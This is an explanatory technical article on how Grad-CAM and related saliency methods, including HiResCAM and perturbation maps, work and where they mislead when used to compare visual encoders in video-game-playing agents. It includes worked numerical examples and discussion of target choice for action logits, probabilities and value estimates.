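# Grad-CAM heatmaps for comparing visual encoders in game-playing agents

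## Agents that play from images, and what a heatmap is meant to show

Gradient-weighted class activation mapping (Grad-CAM) draws a heatmap over an image to mark the regions that contributed most, by one particular calculation, to a neural network's output. It dates from 2017 and was first used on networks that name or describe what is in a photograph. Researchers have since applied it to agents that play video games from the screen image, where the output is an action such as "jump" rather than a label such as "cat". They can use the heatmaps to compare visual encoders, the parts of these agents that turn an image into numbers, by giving two agents the same frame and checking whether their heatmaps highlight the same regions.

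An agent that plays from images receives the image on the screen and sends back keystrokes, much as a person would. *Benchmarking End-to-End Behavioural Cloning on Video Games* (Kanervisto, Pussinen and Hautamäki, 2020) lists as one advantage of this approach that nobody has to modify the game. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces the step from pixels to actions back to work published in 2015 on Atari games. By December 2026 the approach had reached long commercial games. *Lumine 2* (Zou, 2026) reports an agent that finished the main storyline of Cyberpunk 2077 in 23.7 hours from raw pixels, and whose remaining failures had more to do with memory than with handling the controls. Results are much poorer when a general-purpose model has to reason while the game keeps running. *LOLPlay* (Yu, 2026) tested three such models on 36 tasks in League of Legends.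 The best of them, GPT-6 Astra, completed 25%, while experienced human players completed them all.

Some agents play visual games through code rather than from images. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) describes four agents that defeated the game's final dragon in October 2026 by writing 2,783 programs for a library that lets code control a player. A heatmap over the screen would explain little about how these agents played.

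### One frame, from screen to button

The agents in *Visual Encoders for Data-Efficient Imitation Learning in Modern Video Games* (Schäfer, Cao and colleagues, 2025) are a convenient example because their design is simple and their sizes are public. The Minecraft agent's task is to chop a tree within a minute of arriving in a new world.

The agent receives an image of 640 by 360 pixels twenty times per second of game time. Software shrinks each image to the size the visual encoder expects, which is 128 by 128 pixels for several of the encoders, and normalises the colours. A 128 by 128 image has three colour values per pixel, or 49,152 numbers in total. The encoder compresses these into a much shorter list called the embedding, which has 512 numbers in one of the 128-pixel encoders.

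The embedding then goes to the policy head, the part of the network that chooses actions. A small network first converts the embedding to 512 numbers, whatever the encoder's output size. An LSTM (long short-term memory) network then combines the new embedding with a running record of earlier ones. A last small network produces ten numbers, one per control. Eight are action logits for buttons such as attack, jump and sprint. An action logit is a raw score that a fixed formula turns into a probability. With the usual formula, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), a logit z of 0 means a 50% chance of pressing the button and a logit of 2 means about 88%. The other two numbers move the camera sideways and up or down. They have no associated probability, so explanations of camera movements use the raw output value instead of a logit. The game carries out the chosen action, and the process repeats with the new image.

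Newer agents differ most in what the encoder passes to the policy head. *Cortex* (Malyshau, 2026) describes an agent for the shooter Quake whose encoder passes 41 separate vectors per frame. The agent uses four frames spanning 300 milliseconds and outputs 36 logits for keys and mouse buttons, plus two values for mouse movement. *NitroGen* (Magne, Awadalla and colleagues, 2026) introduces a multi-game agent of the same name, whose encoder passes 256 vectors from a single frame. It outputs sixteen steps of controller input at once.

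A single embedding vector has no spatial layout. If the position of a tree matters, the encoder has to express it somewhere in the vector's 512 numbers, and nobody can read the position by looking at them. To make a heatmap over the image, a method like Grad-CAM therefore has to use a layer inside the encoder whose numbers still form a grid.

### Two ways to train the agent, two kinds of encoder

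Schäfer and colleagues trained their agents by behaviour cloning, which means learning to copy recorded play. The training data D consist of pairs (o, a), an image o and the action a that a human player took on seeing it. Training adjusts the network's weights θ to make the following quantity small:

L(θ) = E[ l(a, â) ]

Here â is the action the network produces for image o, l measures how far â is from the human's action, and E is the average over the data. For mouse and joystick movements, l is the squared difference. For buttons, it is cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the network gives the human's choice a lower probability. All the pairs for Minecraft came from 40 minutes of recordings.

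Reinforcement learning doesn't use human examples. The agent plays and receives a reward, such as points or a win, and training makes the actions that led to the reward more likely. Someone has to extract that reward from the game, which is why, according to *Pixels to Play* (2025), the approach is typically limited to one game. The reward may also arrive only at the end, after hundreds of steps, which makes it hard to tell which steps earned it. In *Apprentice*, Zhou, Zeng and colleagues (2026) address this with hand-written programs that read the game's internal state. The programs first demonstrate good play for the agent to copy, then grade the agent's own play step by step.

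Behaviour cloning has two weaknesses that matter for reading heatmaps. The first is that small errors compound, because a slightly wrong move leads to frames that no demonstrator met, where the next move is likely to be worse. Malyshau's Quake agent, trained on samples from some 475 hours of human play, got through the opening areas of the first level in all 20 test episodes but never finished the level, and a second batch of 20 ended the same way. The second weakness is causal confusion. *Playing Minecraft with Behavioural Cloning* (2020) warns that a cloned agent can predict the demonstrator's actions well from something that did not cause them. For example, NitroGen's training videos show the player's controller in a corner of the screen with the pressed buttons lit, and Magne and colleagues masked it so that the network could not read the actions from it. Most shortcuts are harder to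 spot in advance, and people hope, among other things, that heatmaps will reveal them.

An encoder can be trained in two ways. An end-to-end encoder starts from random weights and learns together with the policy head, using only the game task. A frozen pre-trained encoder has already learned from a large collection of other images, usually photographs, and its weights stay fixed while the policy head learns. DINOv2, which recurs throughout the comparisons, is a frozen encoder that its developers trained on unlabelled real-world images. In Schäfer and colleagues' experiments, the end-to-end encoders have between 98,000 and 8.9 million weights, and the frozen ones have between 21 million and 683 million.

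Grad-CAM can run on both frozen and end-to-end encoders, because freezing fixes the weights but does not block gradients. A frozen encoder produces the same embedding for a given frame regardless of what the agent has learned. If two agents share a frozen encoder and their heatmaps for the same frame differ, the difference must come from their policy heads or from what those heads have stored about earlier frames. With end-to-end encoders, the difference could come from anywhere in the network.

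### Grids inside the encoder

Nearly all of these encoders use one of two designs. One is the convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image. Each filter responds to a local pattern, such as an edge in the early layers or something more complicated in later ones, and its responses at all positions form a grid called a channel. A layer's output, called a feature map, is a stack of channels that cover the same locations.

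*Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2018) uses agents small enough to follow by hand. The input is a grey image of 80 by 80 pixels. Each of four convolutional layers has 32 filters and halves the grid's width and height, to 40 by 40, 20 by 20, 10 by 10 and finally 5 by 5. The last layer therefore has 32 channels and 25 locations, one for every 16-by-16 block of pixels, though the filters at each location draw on a wider window of about 31 pixels across. A heatmap made from that layer starts as 25 scores, which software stretches over the whole screen. Even if the result looks smooth, it cannot separate a ball from a paddle edge a few pixels away.

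A vision transformer first cuts the image into squares, typically 14 or 16 pixels wide, and turns each into a vector called a patch token. A 224-pixel image cut into 14-pixel squares gives 16 rows of 16 patch tokens. Many vision transformers add a class token, an extra vector tied to no place in the image, which gathers information from the other tokens and often serves as the output. In every layer, an operation called attention updates each token with a mixture of information from all the tokens, in proportions called attention weights. A patch token in a late layer therefore still corresponds to one square of the image, but its information may have come from distant squares. In a convolutional network, information spreads more gradually, so a feature's position is a better guide to where its information came from.

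### Why look beyond the score

Encoders can be compared by how well agents play with them, but similar scores can hide differences in what the encoders rely on. In Minecraft, Schäfer and colleagues' agent with an end-to-end vision transformer chopped its tree in 24.33% of attempts, and one with a mid-sized frozen DINOv2 did so in 25.33%. These are averages over three seeds (training runs that differ only in their random starting point), and the gap is smaller than the spread between DINOv2's own runs, so the scores don't separate the two. But one encoder was trained on 40 minutes of Minecraft and the other on photographs, so they probably pick out trees differently. For example, one might depend on the trunk and the other on the green of the leaves, which wouldn't affect the scores until the agents met a tree covered in snow.

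A score is even less useful for explaining failure. In Counter-Strike: Global Offensive, a shooter, all the frozen encoders did clearly worse than the best end-to-end ones. Schäfer and colleagues suggest that the game's map is so grey, and enemies contrast so little with the background, that the frozen encoders' embeddings may leave out important information. This is plausible, but the embeddings could also contain the information without the policy head using it. A heatmap centred on the enemies would make the first explanation less likely, but one that did not highlight them would be consistent with both. The training loss L does not settle such questions either. In Minecraft, nearly all the encoders ended with similar losses, although the agents' success rates ranged from 4% to 32%.

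### Three families of method, three kinds of claim

Grad-CAM is one of many saliency methods, the general name for techniques that score the parts of an input by importance. They fall into three families:

- Gradient methods compute how a tiny change in the pixels, or in some layer's activations, would change the output; Grad-CAM belongs here.
- Perturbation methods actually alter part of the image, by blurring it or covering it up, and measure how far the output moves.
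- Attention-weight methods display the mixing proportions inside a transformer and involve no change to the image at all.

All three produce the same sort of picture, a game frame with warm colours on some of it, and the picture invites conclusions of very different strength. The weakest is that *the heatmap highlights this region*. That is a fact about the output of a procedure, given the method, the layer and the action someone chose to explain, and anyone can check it by running the procedure again. A stronger one is that *the network's output depends on this region*, meaning that the action logits would change if the contents of the region did. The strongest is that *the agent acts because of the object there*: it jumps because of the obstacle, it shoots because of the enemy. Authors often write that an encoder "attends to" or "focuses on" the enemy, and the phrase can carry any of the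 three meanings. (It also has nothing to do with attention weights, and people use it of convolutional networks too.)

Greydanus and colleagues studied a Pong agent that beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot the opponent could not return. From watching it play, they thought it was luring the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aiming high. They then made heatmaps by perturbation, blurring one small area of the current frame at a time and recording how much the action logits changed. As the ball approached, the maps highlighted the agent's own paddle and almost nothing else, not even the ball. They concluded instead that the agent had learned a precise sequence of moves that works because the opponent and the ball are fully predictable, and that it had overfitted to this one opponent.

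The highlighting is not in doubt, and the agent's dependence on what is highlighted is well supported, at least for this kind of blur, because the method measures it directly. The explanation of the behaviour is less certain because the agent has an LSTM and the researchers blurred only the current frame, so the ball's course could already have been in memory from earlier frames. An agent that tracked the ball carefully and remembered its path might produce much the same map as one that ignored the ball and played by rote. Telling them apart requires changing the game itself, such as by sending the ball along a path it has never taken and checking whether the paddle still arrives in time.

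*Learning Representations in Video Game Agents with Supervised Contrastive Imitation Learning* (Celemin, Brennan and colleagues, 2025) addresses the same problem by adding a training objective meant to make embeddings capture the factors behind the demonstrator's actions. Its example is a player who jumps whenever an obstacle appears ahead. Suppose a heatmap for such an agent highlights the obstacle just before a jump, and blurring the obstacle lowers the jump logit. The agent might still be responding to the edge of the platform underneath, which the blur also smeared. Removing the obstacle while leaving the platform intact would settle whether the agent is responding to the obstacle, which a heatmap of the original frame cannot do.

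## How Grad-CAM computes a heatmap

Grad-CAM starts from one number the network produces, such as the logit for "attack", and works back to a layer whose features still form a grid. It weights each channel of that layer by how strongly the number depends on it, then adds up the weighted channels and stretches the result over the image. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues introduced the method in *Grad-CAM* (2016; conference version 2017).

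### From one output to a heatmap

Grad-CAM starts with a forward pass, which runs the network from image to outputs, and saves the activations of a target layer that the user picks in advance. In a convolutional network, this is usually the last convolutional layer. Selvaraju and colleagues reason that later layers respond to more meaningful things, such as parts of objects, and that this is the last layer with a spatial layout. A^k is channel k of the target layer, A^k_ij is its activation in row i and column j, and Z is the number of cells in the channel's grid.

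The user also picks the target y, which can be any number that the network computes through differentiable steps. For an image classifier, Selvaraju and colleagues use the raw score of one class, before softmax turns the scores into probabilities. For an agent, y might be the logit for jumping, so one frame has as many possible heatmaps as the agent has outputs. Raw scores avoid a problem with very confident networks. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (Cai, 2025) gives the example of a classifier that assigned "axolotl" a probability within 10^−15 of 1. The gradients of that probability nearly vanished and the heatmap failed to highlight the animal, while a heatmap for the raw score did highlight it.

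A backward pass then computes the gradient ∂y/∂A^k_ij for every cell of every channel. This is the rate at which y changes with that activation when the rest of the layer is held fixed. The backward pass is the same backpropagation used in training, except that it stops at the target layer and doesn't update the network's weights. In an agent, the gradient passes through the policy head before it reaches the encoder, so the heatmap depends on both.

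Next comes the step that gives the method its character. Grad-CAM averages the gradients of each channel over all its cells to get a single importance weight, α_k:

α_k = (1/Z) Σ_i Σ_j ∂y/∂A^k_ij

It multiplies each channel by its weight, adds the channels together cell by cell, and sets negative totals to zero:

L_ij = ReLU( Σ_k α_k A^k_ij )

Here ReLU (rectified linear unit) returns x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. The map L has the same grid as the target layer, which is 14 by 14 in the VGG-16 classifier that Selvaraju and colleagues used most. Software enlarges L to the image's size by bilinear interpolation, which fills the space between cell centres with a smooth blend of the neighbouring values. The final step is to rescale the map for display, normally to run from 0 to 1. Selvaraju, Das and colleagues (2016) mention this step in *Grad-CAM*, a shorter paper with the same main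 title.

### A two-by-two example

Suppose that the target layer has two channels on a grid of two rows and two columns, with a semicolon separating the rows:

| | Activations | Gradients of y | Importance weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel 1 | [4, 2; 0, 0] | [2, 0; 1, 1] | (2 + 0 + 1 + 1)/4 = 1 |
| Channel 2 | [0, 1; 3, 1] | [−1, −1; −2, 0] | (−1 − 1 − 2 + 0)/4 = −1 |

The weighted sum is channel 1 minus channel 2, or [4, 1; −3, −1]. The ReLU turns this into [4, 1; 0, 0], and dividing by the largest value gives [1, 0.25; 0, 0]. When this map is stretched to four pixels by four, the top row of the heatmap is roughly 1, 0.81, 0.44, 0.25. The two middle values come from interpolation, not from the network.

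For example, y could be the logit for "attack", with channel 1 responding to tree bark and channel 2 to water. The heatmap would show the bark at the top left in the warmest colour. The water at the bottom left lowers the weighted sum by 3, nearly as much as the bark raises it, but after the ReLU the water looks the same as a patch of sky with no effect.

### What the finishing steps hide

Selvaraju and colleagues added the ReLU to keep only the features that support the chosen class, because they expected negative cells to belong to other objects in the picture. In their tests on locating objects, removing it raised the error from 59.65% to 74.98%. This is a good reason to keep the ReLU for finding objects, but explaining an agent's action may require the negative values too. An agent may stop at the edge of a cliff because the cliff lowers the logit for "forward", and the standard heatmap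 for "forward" would leave the cliff blank. Selvaraju and colleagues suggest reversing the sign of the gradients to draw a second map of whatever counts against the output. Cai suggests that the map before the ReLU is the proper explanation. The ReLU needs even more care with continuous actions, where a negative value can simply mean "left".

As the Atari example showed, enlarging the map adds no detail. In *SVD-Fusion CAM*, Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026) calculate from this that an object must be about two cells wide and two cells high for the map's peak to land on it reliably. They tested Grad-CAM on brain scans with a final grid of 8 by 8 cells. The peak fell inside 1.3% of pituitary tumours, which covered 0.9 of a cell on average, and 46.9% of meningiomas, which covered about three cells. Size does not explain everything, since the peak fell inside only 9.4% of gliomas,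 which covered 2.5 cells, perhaps because the classifier was using the tissue around the tumour.

Many objects in a game are too small by the same rule. If an encoder takes 128-pixel images and ends in an 8 by 8 grid, a 2 by 2 block of cells covers 32 by 32 pixels. On the 640 by 360 screen of the Minecraft agent described earlier, that block covers 160 by 90 pixels, which is far larger than most distant enemies.

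Rescaling each map to its own maximum removes information about how strong the effect was. If every gradient in the two-by-two example were a thousand times smaller, the final map would be identical. Two agents might see the same frame, one with an attack logit that depends strongly on the tree and the other with an attack logit that barely changes whatever is on the screen, and both heatmaps would peak at 1. Selvaraju and colleagues added faint noise to a photograph of a dog and a cat until the classifier was more than 99.99% sure that it showed an airliner and gave "boxer" (the dog) a probability of about 10^−20. The Grad-CAM map for "boxer" still picked out the dog. They count this as robustness to the noise, which is reasonable if the aim is to locate the dog. But a heatmap for "jump" can look just as convincing on a frame where the agent has almost no chance of jumping.

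Some software subtracts the map's minimum before dividing, which can exaggerate differences. For example, the almost even map [10, 9; 9, 9] becomes [1, 0; 0, 0]. Publishing the original range next to each picture would help readers compare frames from one agent. It would help less with comparing encoders, because their activations and the agents' logits may be on different scales.

### Where averaging loses nothing

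Grad-CAM grew out of an older method called class activation mapping, or CAM, which needs no gradients. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, designed it for networks with a particular ending. The last convolutional layer feeds global average pooling, which replaces each channel by its mean, and a single linear layer turns these means into class scores. If w_k is the weight that connects channel k to the chosen class, and the constant term is left out, the score is

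y = Σ_k w_k × (1/Z) Σ_i Σ_j A^k_ij

The order of the sums makes no difference, so the score is also the average, over all cells, of this map:

CAM_ij = Σ_k w_k A^k_ij

Each cell of the map is therefore that location's exact contribution to the score, up to the constant factor 1/Z.

For such a network, Grad-CAM produces the same heatmap as CAM, apart from Grad-CAM's ReLU. Raising any activation in channel k by a small amount raises the channel's mean by 1/Z of that amount, so the gradient is w_k/Z in every cell, and the average gradient α_k is also w_k/Z. The weighted sum is therefore the CAM map divided by Z, and the software removes this factor when it rescales the map.

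Most networks of the time did not end this way, so researchers had to rebuild and retrain them before using CAM. Selvaraju and colleagues report that this raised the share of photographs VGG-16 misclassified from 30.38% to 33.40%. Grad-CAM avoids this loss of accuracy because it doesn't change the network.

Part of this argument applies to game-playing agents, whose encoders feed a policy head with several layers and often a memory. If the target layer leads straight into global average pooling, everything after it receives only the channel means. The gradient is then the same in every cell of a channel, however complicated the policy head is, so averaging it loses nothing. But the cells no longer add up to the logit. A gradient describes the effect of small changes, and a nonlinear policy head may respond quite differently to a large one, such as an enemy disappearing.

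### Where averaging does harm

An encoder can also flatten its grid instead of pooling it. A 5 by 5 grid with 32 channels, like the one in the small Atari agents, becomes a list of 800 numbers, and the next layer can have a separate weight for each. Separate weights are useful in a game because the agent needs to act differently depending on whether an enemy is on the left or the right. They also allow the gradients within a channel to differ from cell to cell.

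Grad-CAM can highlight a place that has no effect on the output y. For example, suppose one channel has activations [3, 3; 0, 0] and gradients [2, 0; 0, 0], and y is a linear function of the activations. The top left cell contributes 2 × 3 = 6 to y, and the top right cell contributes nothing. Grad-CAM averages the gradients to 0.5 and multiplies the whole channel by that, so both top cells get a score of 1.5.

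Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, identified this flaw and proposed leaving out the average. Their method, HiResCAM, multiplies each activation by its own gradient and then adds up the channels:

H_ij = Σ_k (∂y/∂A^k_ij) × A^k_ij

In the example this gives 6 and 0, which are the true contributions. Draelos and Carin prove that the same holds for any convolutional network that ends in one fully connected layer, if the target layer is the last convolutional one. The gradients there are the fully connected layer's weights, so the products are the terms that the network sums to get the score. If the network applies global average pooling before the fully connected layer, HiResCAM and Grad-CAM give identical maps.

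Averaging can also remove an important channel from the heatmap. Suppose a channel responds to enemies, and the gradient of the logit for a "turn right" button is +1 in every cell on the right half of the screen and −1 in every cell on the left half. The average is 0, so Grad-CAM gives the channel no weight, even though it determines which way the agent turns.

Draelos and Carin compared Grad-CAM and HiResCAM on photographs, using two classifiers modified to end in one fully connected layer without pooling. The Grad-CAM maps differed from the true contributions for all 20 kinds of object. The researchers also showed paid volunteers pairs of maps without saying which was which. For most kinds of object, the volunteers more often judged the Grad-CAM map to be bigger, rounder and more focused on the object, so the less accurate map was often the more persuasive one. For dogs, they called the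 Grad-CAM map bigger 71% of the time and the HiResCAM map bigger 14% of the time. On chest scans, the error could be more seriously misleading. For some lung abnormalities, Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs.

*CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau, 2024) gives the clearest demonstration that Grad-CAM can highlight parts of an image that cannot affect the network's output. It used a classifier similar to VGG-16 in which all the weights from the bottom nine rows of the last 14 by 14 grid to the next layer were permanently set to zero. Filters near the boundary draw on pixels below their own cells, so this cut off only the bottom 24% of the image, rather than the bottom nine fourteenths. The network still learned to classify well, with the right answer among its top five predictions 87.0% of the time, compared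 with 90.4% without the zeroed weights. The paper then tested two sets of 100 images, each image showing one animal in the part the network used and another of the same kind in the part that was cut off. About 22% of the strength of the Grad-CAM maps (measured by the square root of the summed squares) lay in the cut-off part, compared with exactly 0 for HiResCAM.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove that, for a simple network with random weights, more than 20 filters and half of its grid cut off in the same way, the expected Grad-CAM score is positive wherever the image contains anything at all, including the invisible half. The experiment on the trained network is stronger evidence, because random weights make the sum as likely to be negative as positive. Its expected value is therefore zero before the ReLU, and becomes positive only because the ReLU sets negative values to zero.

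In this test, HiResCAM's map was blank over the bottom 61% of the image, although the network received input from more than half of that area. This happened because the enlargement step draws each cell over only its own square of the image, while the filters that produce the cell take input from a wider window. Grad-CAM maps are enlarged the same way, so they have the same inaccuracy.

HiResCAM's guarantee does not hold for most agents, because their policy heads have more than one layer. HiResCAM is still guaranteed to leave a cell blank if the output cannot depend on it, because the gradient there is zero whatever the later layers are. But a blank cell does not prove that the output cannot depend on it, since a larger change to a cell with zero gradient can still affect the output.

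### The case for averaging

Selvaraju and colleagues argued that Grad-CAM is practical because it needs one forward pass and part of a backward pass, works on almost any convolutional network without retraining, and, unlike many earlier gradient methods, gives different maps for different outputs. They also tested its faithfulness by covering patches of 2,510 photographs and recording how much the class score changed. The rank correlation between these changes and the maps was 0.254 for Grad-CAM, 0.208 for CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation, an older gradient method. Even 0.254 is a weak correlation, so the Grad-CAM maps missed much of the order in which patches mattered.

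Cai treats the cells of the grid as players in a cooperative game and divides the network's output among them by Shapley values, which credit each player with their average added contribution over all the orders in which the players could join. If the output responds linearly to the activations, a cell's Shapley value is exactly its HiResCAM score. Grad-CAM lacks this property, but Cai argues that it may be more dependable because it averages the gradients, which can be noisy or vanish in deep networks, and keeps the activations whole, which preserves the layout of the image. This is reasonable where the variation in gradients between cells is noise, but if an encoder has learned to treat left and right differently, the heatmap ought to show that variation.

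Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues measured how much averaging the gradients leaves out. They describe averaging as fitting one fixed pattern, with the same value in every cell, to the gradients of all the channels, and they prove that this can never fit better than the best single pattern for those gradients. On real images, the best pattern captured only 30–35% of the gradients' total squared size, so the uniform pattern captured no more than that. In tests that deleted or restored pixels in the order given by the heatmap, on 180 photographs and 180 brain scans, HiResCAM's average results were slightly better than Grad-CAM's throughout. On photographs, for example, the area under the deletion curve, where lower is better, was 0.341 for HiResCAM and 0.361 for Grad-CAM.

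On this evidence, HiResCAM is the better default when the target layer does not lead straight into average pooling. When the layer does, the two methods produce the same map, so HiResCAM works equally well. Comparing the two maps is also a useful check on a published Grad-CAM map, and it takes little extra computation because both methods use the same gradients. A large difference means that averaging the gradients has hidden variation between locations.

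### Why finding the object is a different test

Grad-CAM earned much of its early reputation by how well it found objects. The ImageNet localisation challenge required a program to name the main object in a photograph and draw a box around it. Selvaraju and colleagues kept the part of the heatmap above 15% of its maximum and drew a box around the largest connected piece. With VGG-16, Grad-CAM's error was 56.51% when only the network's first guess counted, against 57.20% for CAM on a retrained version of the network. When the network had five guesses, CAM had the lower error, at 45.14% against 46.41% for Grad-CAM.

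These figures are now outdated, and they were a poor measure of the maps' quality even when they were published. A wrong name counted as an error however good the box was, and CAM's retrained network got more names wrong. The published figures imply that, among the photographs each network named correctly on its first guess, Grad-CAM's box was good enough for about 62% and CAM's for about 64%, so Grad-CAM's lead on the first guess came from the better classifier.

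The deeper problem is that the challenge scores a map on how well it covers the object, whether or not the network used the object. Draelos and Carin give the example of a classifier that recognises trains by the tracks. A faithful heatmap would highlight the tracks and score poorly, while a map that wrongly highlighted the train would score well. In their own tests, Grad-CAM overlapped the labelled objects slightly better than HiResCAM did, although HiResCAM was exactly right about what those networks had used. Selvaraju and colleagues found something similar when they replaced every gradient with its absolute value. The localisation error fell from 59.65% to 58.19%, even though this change discards the difference between features that raise the class score and features that lower it.

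Grad-CAM heatmaps can reveal that a classifier relies on unexpected features. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a classifier to tell doctors from nurses using pictures from an image search, but it got only 82% right on a more balanced set. The heatmaps highlighted faces and hairstyles. In the training pictures, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women, so the researchers suspected that the classifier was relying on gender. To test this, they added male nurses and female doctors, kept the total number of pictures the same, and retrained the classifier. Accuracy rose to 90%.

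## Which output to explain when the network chooses actions

The obvious target for Grad-CAM in a classifier is the score of the predicted class, but an agent has several possible targets. The Minecraft agent described earlier has ten outputs per frame, and many agents trained by reinforcement learning also output an estimate of how well the game is going. Grad-CAM can explain any of these outputs, or a combination such as a sum or a difference. Heatmaps for different targets show different things about the same frame, so heatmaps from two encoders are comparable only if they explain the same target.

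### The chosen action's logit or its probability

The simplest target is the logit, or raw score, of the action the agent chose. *Visual Rationalizations in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Atari Games* (Weitkamp, van der Pol and Akata, 2019) uses this target for three Atari games. The heatmap then shows what in the frame raises that action's logit. Whether this also explains the choice depends on how the agent turns logits into actions.

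The Minecraft agent decides on each button separately, so its attack logit alone determines the probability p of attacking. The logit and the probability give the same heatmap. The gradient of p is the gradient of the logit multiplied by p(1 − p), which is positive and the same for every cell and channel, so rescaling the heatmap removes this factor.

Atari agents usually pick exactly one action at a time. A softmax turns their logits y into probabilities that sum to 1:

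p_a = e^(y_a) / Σ_b e^(y_b)

Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the action probabilities, so part of the screen can raise the chosen action's logit without making that action more likely. Suppose an explosion contributes 5 to every logit, and an enemy contributes 2 to the "fire" logit only. The heatmap for the "fire" logit shows the explosion in the warmest colour, although the agent would be just as likely to fire without it.

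Using the probability as the target solves this problem, as its gradient shows:

∇p_a = p_a(1 − p_a) × (∇y_a − Σ_{b≠a} w_b ∇y_b), where w_b = p_b/(1 − p_a)

The expression in the second pair of brackets is the gradient of the chosen logit minus a weighted average of the gradients of the other logits, with more likely actions given more weight. The explosion now contributes 5 − 5 = 0, and only the enemy remains. The map now explains why the network chose this action rather than the likely alternatives. If the probabilities are 0.50 for "left", 0.49 for "right" and 0.01 for "fire", the map for "left" is almost entirely a contrast with "right". On the next frame the main alternative may be "fire", so the comparison can change from frame to frame in a video of these maps.

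Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, compared Grad-CAM maps of the logit and of the probability on a bird species classifier, using photographs on which the second most likely species had a probability above 0.1. They kept the regions that each map marked as supporting the second species and blurred the rest. On the original photographs, that species had 29% of the probability shared by the top two. Its share rose to 46% with the logit maps and to 76% with the probability maps. The probability maps were therefore much better at showing what separates two close candidates, at least in photographs.

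Many agents pick each action at random, weighted by the network's probabilities, and neither target fully explains an action picked this way. *Visual Diagnostics for Deep Reinforcement Learning Policy Development* (Luo, Green and colleagues, 2018) shows a heatmap for a simulated drone that went left although "left" had a low probability. The heatmap can show what contributed to that probability, but nothing in the image explains the random draw.

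### The difference between two logits

To see why the agent went left rather than right, one can use the difference y_left − y_right as the target. Under a softmax, this difference equals log(p_left/p_right), so the other actions don't affect it. Every step of Grad-CAM before the ReLU is linear in the target, so the map for the difference is the map for "left" minus the map for "right". The maps have to be subtracted before the ReLU and the rescaling, because those steps remove information needed for the subtraction. A difference is less useful for the Minecraft agent's buttons, because that agent can attack and jump at once and each logit already compares pressing a button with not pressing it.

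*Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) introduces SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), another way to focus on one action. SARFA is a perturbation method, but it addresses the same problem. In one of the paper's chess positions, the program Stockfish moves a bishop to trap Black's rook and queen. White's queen plays no part in the trap, but removing it lowers the expected result of every move, so older methods marked it as important.

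SARFA removes one piece at a time and makes two measurements. The first is Δp, the fall in the chosen move's softmax probability. The second is D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) between the other moves' relative probabilities before and after the removal. The piece's score is

S = 2KΔp/(K + Δp), where K = 1/(1 + D)

If removing a piece lowers the chosen move's probability by 0.4 without changing the other moves' probabilities relative to one another, then K = 1 and the score is 0.57. If the drop is the same but D is 3, K falls to 0.25 and the score to 0.31.

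Forty chess players solved 72% of puzzles with SARFA's maps, 57% with no map and 41% with maps from Greydanus and colleagues' method, which adds up the changes over all actions. A map that explains the wrong thing can apparently be worse than none. The test measured how useful the maps are to people, though, and a map could help a player find a good move without matching the program's calculation.

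The penalty for affecting other moves is also debatable. In the same position, removing a black pawn makes a different bishop move more attractive, so SARFA downweights the pawn as irrelevant to the move Stockfish chose. But the pawn helps explain why Stockfish preferred one bishop move to the other, and the difference between the two moves' scores would show the pawn's effect.

### The value estimate

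Many reinforcement-learning agents also output a value estimate, which predicts future reward. A heatmap for this output shows which parts of the frame raise the estimate. In chess, White's queen belongs on this map even when it has nothing to do with the next move. Greydanus and colleagues drew separate maps for the policy and the value for this reason.

Value maps can help with debugging. For *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro (2020) built an agent with one stream of layers for the value of the situation and another for the advantage of each action over the rest. The agent scored well, so they had no reason to suspect a fault until guided backpropagation maps showed strong but chaotic gradients in the value stream. This led them to two programming errors.

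*Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses value gradients in training. It keeps the pixels with the largest value gradients, masks the rest, and uses the result to guide what the encoder learns. Value heatmaps for such an encoder would be poor independent evidence that it relies on the right regions, because training pushed it towards regions that a similar map had picked out.

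The value estimate is often unavailable for comparing encoders. An agent trained only by behaviour cloning normally has none, and in reinforcement learning the network that estimates value may not receive the image. In *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo* (Vasco, Seno and colleagues, 2024), the value network receives the shape of the track instead of the camera view, so its estimate has no gradient with respect to the image.

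### Outputs that can be negative

Suppose that an agent's horizontal camera output y runs from −1 (hard left) to +1 (hard right). An enemy on the left pushes it towards the left, a doorway on the right pulls it slightly the other way, and the result is −0.8. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the output is exactly the sum of the cells in Grad-CAM's map before the ReLU:

| | Enemy on the left | Centre | Doorway on the right |
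|---|---|---|---|
| Map for y before the ReLU | −1.0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Finished heatmap for y | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Finished heatmap for −y | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The standard heatmap omits the enemy, which is the reason for the turn, and shows the doorway in the warmest colour. Taking −y as the target reverses every sign before the ReLU and restores the enemy. Selvaraju and colleagues suggested this reversed-sign map for showing evidence against a class, but here it shows the main evidence for the agent's action.

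It is safer to draw maps for both y and −y, or one map with different colours for the two directions, than to explain only y when the output is positive and only −y when it is negative. Choosing by sign is reasonable away from zero but fails near it. With equally threatening enemies on both sides, the map before the ReLU might be [−1, 0, 1] and the output 0, and each target would show only one of the enemies.

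Explaining even a clearly positive output may require the negative map. In Vasco and colleagues' racing agent, one number controls both pedals, from −1 for full braking to +1 for full throttle. If the agent eases off from 1 to 0.3 as a bend approaches, the output is still positive, but the bend is evidence against throttle. A map for +y highlights the evidence for accelerating and may leave the bend blank, so a map for −y is more useful for seeing why the car isn't accelerating harder.

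### All actions in one heatmap

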